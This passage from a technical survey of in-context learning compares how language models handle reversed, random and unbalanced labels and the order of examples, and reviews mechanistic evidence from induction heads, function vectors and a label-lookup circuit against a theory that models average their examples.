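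With eight reversed examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 90.4% to 47.4%. There are only two labels, so its answers matched the reversed labels on the other 52.6%. A single reversed example had lowered accuracy on sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 points, so the effect grew with the number of examples. GPT-3, which has more than 20 times as many weights, needed 32 examples to fall to chance accuracy. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but model size alone clearly doesn't determine whether a model follows reversed labels.

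Remapping was harder with more classes. On news topics, the same model gave the true label for 44% of items, the label implied by the examples for 21%, and an answer that matched neither for 35%. Conflicting examples can therefore disrupt a model's answers without teaching it the new mapping.

Other recent results also suggest that how well models follow reversed labels depends on the task. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "Yes" and "No" in a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Models given only the prompt struggled severely, while fine-tuned models did much better. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), however, all the models tested could learn reversed labels on tasks about understanding a given text. These included state-space models, which process text without attention, so following reversed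 labels is not evidence of any particular attention mechanism.

Real labels still help newer models. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) used a Mistral model to detect illicit advertising. The model was less accurate with 32 unlabelled examples than with none, and abstract labels helped less than meaningful ones at every prompt length. Averaging would not produce the first result, because it ignores unlabelled points and so they can't reduce its accuracy.

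### Prompts with up to 100 examples

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, by Adrian de Wynter, avoids familiar tasks and label words. It tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 on nine formal problems, such as deciding whether a string contains a certain pattern or whether a path through a maze is valid. The prompts had up to 100 examples. Because 5% of the labels in the data were wrong, a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score 95%.

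The best average scores mostly came with 50 to 100 examples, far more than most earlier studies had used. Longer prompts also reduced the differences between models. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low but came close to that of normal prompts as the number of examples grew, so by then the examples must have supplied most of the information.

However, more examples didn't make all tasks learnable. The models reached 94% on finding a pattern but only 63% on checking a path through a maze, although a finite-state machine can solve both. Accuracy also fell when the test items came from a different distribution than the examples, and it fell most when the models reasoned step by step. Averaging gives no useful prediction for these tasks because their rules don't compare two class means in any obvious representation.

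### Partly wrong labels

An averaging rule's accuracy should fall steeply as the share of wrong labels rises from none to all, passing through 50% when half are wrong. Min and colleagues varied this share and found that accuracy barely changed in most of their comparisons. Text-davinci-002's accuracy was 22.5% with all labels reversed, so it must have fallen much more steeply, as an averaging rule's would.

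The effect of random labels depends on the number of examples as well as the model. Lin and Lee argue that a model can retrieve a familiar task from a few randomly labelled examples, but begins to learn the random labels when given many. They say earlier studies missed this because their prompts were too short. With longer prompts, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT-4 lost accuracy as predicted.

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theoretical reason why small and large models differ. In its simplified setting, small models focus on the most important features of the input, while larger models also use less important and noisy features, which gives them more ways to fit wrong labels. In terms of the Gaussian tasks, the larger models work in a higher dimension $d$.

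These behavioural studies test language models on new items and never on a mislabelled example already in the prompt, so they don't show whether the models exhibit benign overfitting in context.

### Unequal labels and the order of examples

A prompt with a single example is completely unbalanced because it shows only one class. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) varied the label of that example in natural language inference. On one dataset, Llama 3.2's calibration error was 0.26 with no example, 0.28 after an example labelled "entailment" (one sentence follows from the other), and 0.32 or 0.61 after examples with the other two labels. A single labelled example can therefore shift predictions towards or away from a class without teaching the model anything useful about the boundary between classes.

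De Wynter tried the opposite extreme, long prompts in which every example had a negative label, and found that GPT-4o's average accuracy was at least as high as with mixed labels. But GPT-4o averaged only 43% to 58% across the main prompting styles, partly because answers in the wrong format counted as errors. The test sets were balanced, so always answering "negative" in the right format would have scored about 50%. Separate accuracies for the two classes would show whether GPT-4o did more than answer "negative".

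Results on the order of examples seem to conflict. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* reports that reordering the same examples changes average accuracy little. Kossen and colleagues, however, reversed the meaning of the labels halfway through the prompt. After equally many examples under each rule, the models favoured the rule they had seen last, whereas averaging the examples would have favoured neither.

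Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, suggest how both findings can hold. They reordered the examples in prompts for small language models and measured the margin, the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct and the wrong label. On half of the prompts, the margin changed by more than 1, which multiplies or divides the odds by at least 2.7. The average margin over thousands of prompts stayed the same because these changes went in both directions. Language models' predictions on individual prompts therefore depend on the order of the examples, even where their overall accuracy does not.

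### Comparisons with gradient descent

A model's behaviour alone can't show how it arrives at its answers. One step of gradient descent from zero gives the same rule as averaging, so finding gradient descent inside a pretrained model would support the view that the model is averaging.

Dai and colleagues reported in 2023 that learning from a prompt resembles fine-tuning on the same examples by several measures. This evidence is correlational, and the measures may not detect learning at all. Deutch and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2024) that untrained networks, which can't learn from context, scored about as high. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi compared the two processes in LLaMA-7B and found that they changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. The two processes also differ in their sensitivity to the order of the examples.

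So there is little reason to think that language models run ordinary gradient descent on their prompts. They could still average the labelled examples in some internal representation, and a comparison with fine-tuning might not reveal this.

### Induction heads and function vectors

Researchers get stronger evidence by changing the network and observing the effect. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) removed induction heads from trained language models. In small models made only of attention layers, this eliminated almost all in-context learning. The paper did not run this experiment on its large models, and it describes the evidence for models with fully connected layers as only suggestive. It also measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones, which is a different ability from classifying reviews.

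*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) removed parts of OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion weights, and tested it on 14 tasks. Removing about 70% of the attention heads reduced performance only slightly. The important heads were largely the same across tasks and prompt lengths. A small set of heads scored high on matching and copying, as induction heads should, but these scores don't measure how much a task depends on a head.

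A second group of heads carries a function vector, also called a task vector, which is an internal direction that encodes the task shown by the examples. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. According to Gao and Gao, Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues showed in 2023 that a handful of heads bring a compact description of the task to the query.

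*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads by removing each group from 12 language models. Accuracy with a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, which may be why earlier work gave induction heads so much credit.

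Function vectors are consistent with averaging, but they aren't evidence for it. Like a function vector, the signed average $h$ is a single vector that summarises the examples and determines the answer to every query. But a vector that merely identifies a known task, such as "sentiment", would produce the same experimental results. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to check whether the vector changes gradually as individual examples change, and whether it points in the direction that the class averages imply.

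### A subspace that may hold the answer

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, start from a theory close to Magen and Vardi's. They assume regression tasks whose weight vectors all lie in an $r$-dimensional subspace, and show that the error in estimating the task then depends on $r$ rather than the full dimension. From this they predict that most of a language model's information about the task will lie in a few internal dimensions.

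Llama-3-8B was tested on 34 kinds of factual relation, such as countries and their capitals, with 12 examples per prompt. Its accuracy was 66.0% with good examples and 40.0% in the baseline condition. Copying 73 selected activation dimensions out of 4,096 from the run with good examples into the baseline run raised accuracy to 60.5%, closing 78.8% of the gap. Copying all the other dimensions had no effect.

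This result is causal, but the 73 dimensions may encode the answer more than the task. Tang and colleagues chose them by how strongly they varied with the output vectors of the correct answers. They also copied activations between two runs on the same question, at layer 30 of a 32-layer model. By that layer the model may have largely computed the answer "Paris", and copying those dimensions could just transfer that word. Copying the subspace from one country's prompt to another's would be a better test, because only the relation "capital of" should transfer.

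A further experiment weakens the claim that the other dimensions contribute almost nothing. When Tang and colleagues added the changes produced by 12 examples to a run without examples, accuracy was about 66% with the selected dimensions and 58% with the remaining ones.

The closest evidence that language models average their examples is correlational. As the number of examples grew from one to ten, the models' internal estimates of a relation varied less from prompt to prompt, as an average would. But most methods of combining evidence would produce the same pattern, and the tasks have no classes whose means a model could compare.

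### How small models look up a label

Gao and Gao studied a task much closer to the Gaussian ones. They gave three open models with 3 to 4 billion weights up to 12 sentences from two classes, labelled with words such as "foo" and "bar". They traced the computation by changing one sentence or label, copying selected activations between the original and changed runs, and measuring how the margin moved. They also removed groups of heads and compared the effect with removing random heads from the same layers.

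The model works in three steps:

1. In the middle layers, about 20 heads write the class of each sentence into the label token that follows it.
2. At the query, other heads work out the class of the new sentence.
3. In the upper layers, about 90 "reader" heads compare this class with the one stored at each label token and copy the labels that match.

In Qwen3-4B, replacing one sentence with a sentence of the other class shifted the margin by 2.87, and most of the shift passed through the stored classes. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class and length shifted the margin by only 0.08. Removing 20 of the reader heads lowered the margin by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads had almost no effect.

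This is partly the averaging picture. For two classes, what the model stores about a sentence is its position along a single direction. Call this position $c_i$ for example $i$ and $c$ for the query. A typical reader gives a matching example only about 1.2 to 1.5 times the weight of a non-matching one, and with such even weights softmax attention acts much like linear attention. The part of its output that depends on the query is then roughly proportional to

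$$\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M y_i c_i\Big)\,c ,$$

which is $h^\top x$ with one-dimensional inputs. The total attention that a reader gives to matching examples is also nearly constant for long prompts. One head gave them 18% when there were six and 19% when there were nine. Additional examples share this amount, so the head averages over them and does not add them up.

The main difference from the theory is the dimension. With $\tilde R = 2$, one example allows 65% accuracy on a Gaussian task in 100 dimensions but 96% in one dimension, because there is hardly anything left to estimate. Pretraining has already found the direction that separates the classes, so the prompt only has to attach labels to its two ends. This would explain why abstract labels can work as well as real ones after 16 examples.

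Some rules, such as whether a word has an even number of letters, don't appear as a direction in the model, and the model didn't learn them however many examples it was given. When Gao and Gao wrote the correct class into the label tokens by hand, accuracy on such rules rose from 50% to 71%, so the parts of the model that read those tokens could use the information once it was there.

### Parts of the circuit that averaging lacks

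In Qwen3-4B, the readers work properly only if some label occurs more than once in the prompt. Early-layer heads detect repeated labels and send a signal to the query. Without this signal, the readers attend to the first token of the prompt, which contains nothing useful to copy. The model predicted the correct label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six.

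This rise is steeper than averaging can produce. Under the straight-line formula for $1/z^2$, tripling the number of examples can raise accuracy on a two-class task from 80% to at most 93%. The comparison isn't exact, because the model can also fail by answering with something other than a label. But the repetition signal explains why short prompts do worse than they would under an averaging rule.

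The readers give the last example roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first. This loses little information, since 12 examples weighted this way carry about as much as 11 equally weighted ones, but it pulls the answer towards the latest label. Another group of about two dozen heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, pushes the answer away from that label. Removing them nearly tripled the average margin but biased the model towards whichever label came last. The final fully connected layers add a bias towards the most common label in the prompt.

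When the label words are meaningful, the same kinds of heads carry the influence of the examples, while other parts of the network carry the influence of the words' meaning. A model given reversed labels therefore combines two opposing influences. This fits the half-and-half answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the lasting loss of confidence that Kossen and colleagues measured, although neither experiment examined the models' internals.

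A model that relied on this circuit alone would classify new sentences correctly even with a few wrong labels among its examples, and would also correct a mislabelled example that came back as the query. In the Gaussian theory, a layer repeats a wrong label because of the example's own noise. The readers receive almost none of that noise, since only the sentence's class reaches them. The score of a mislabelled example was $d - (M - 2F)\tilde R^2$, where $F$ is the number of wrong labels. With $d = 1$, $M = 12$, $F = 2$ and $\tilde R = 2$, it is $-31$, so the correct examples easily outweigh the wrong label.

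Induction heads could make a language model repeat a wrong label from its prompt by matching the exact words of the mislabelled sentence. To distinguish this from the kind of memorisation that Frei and Vardi proved for the linear layer, an experimenter could mislabel two of 12 sentences and then ask about one of them, first word for word and then in a paraphrase. If the model repeated the wrong label only for the exact copy, the cause would be text matching.
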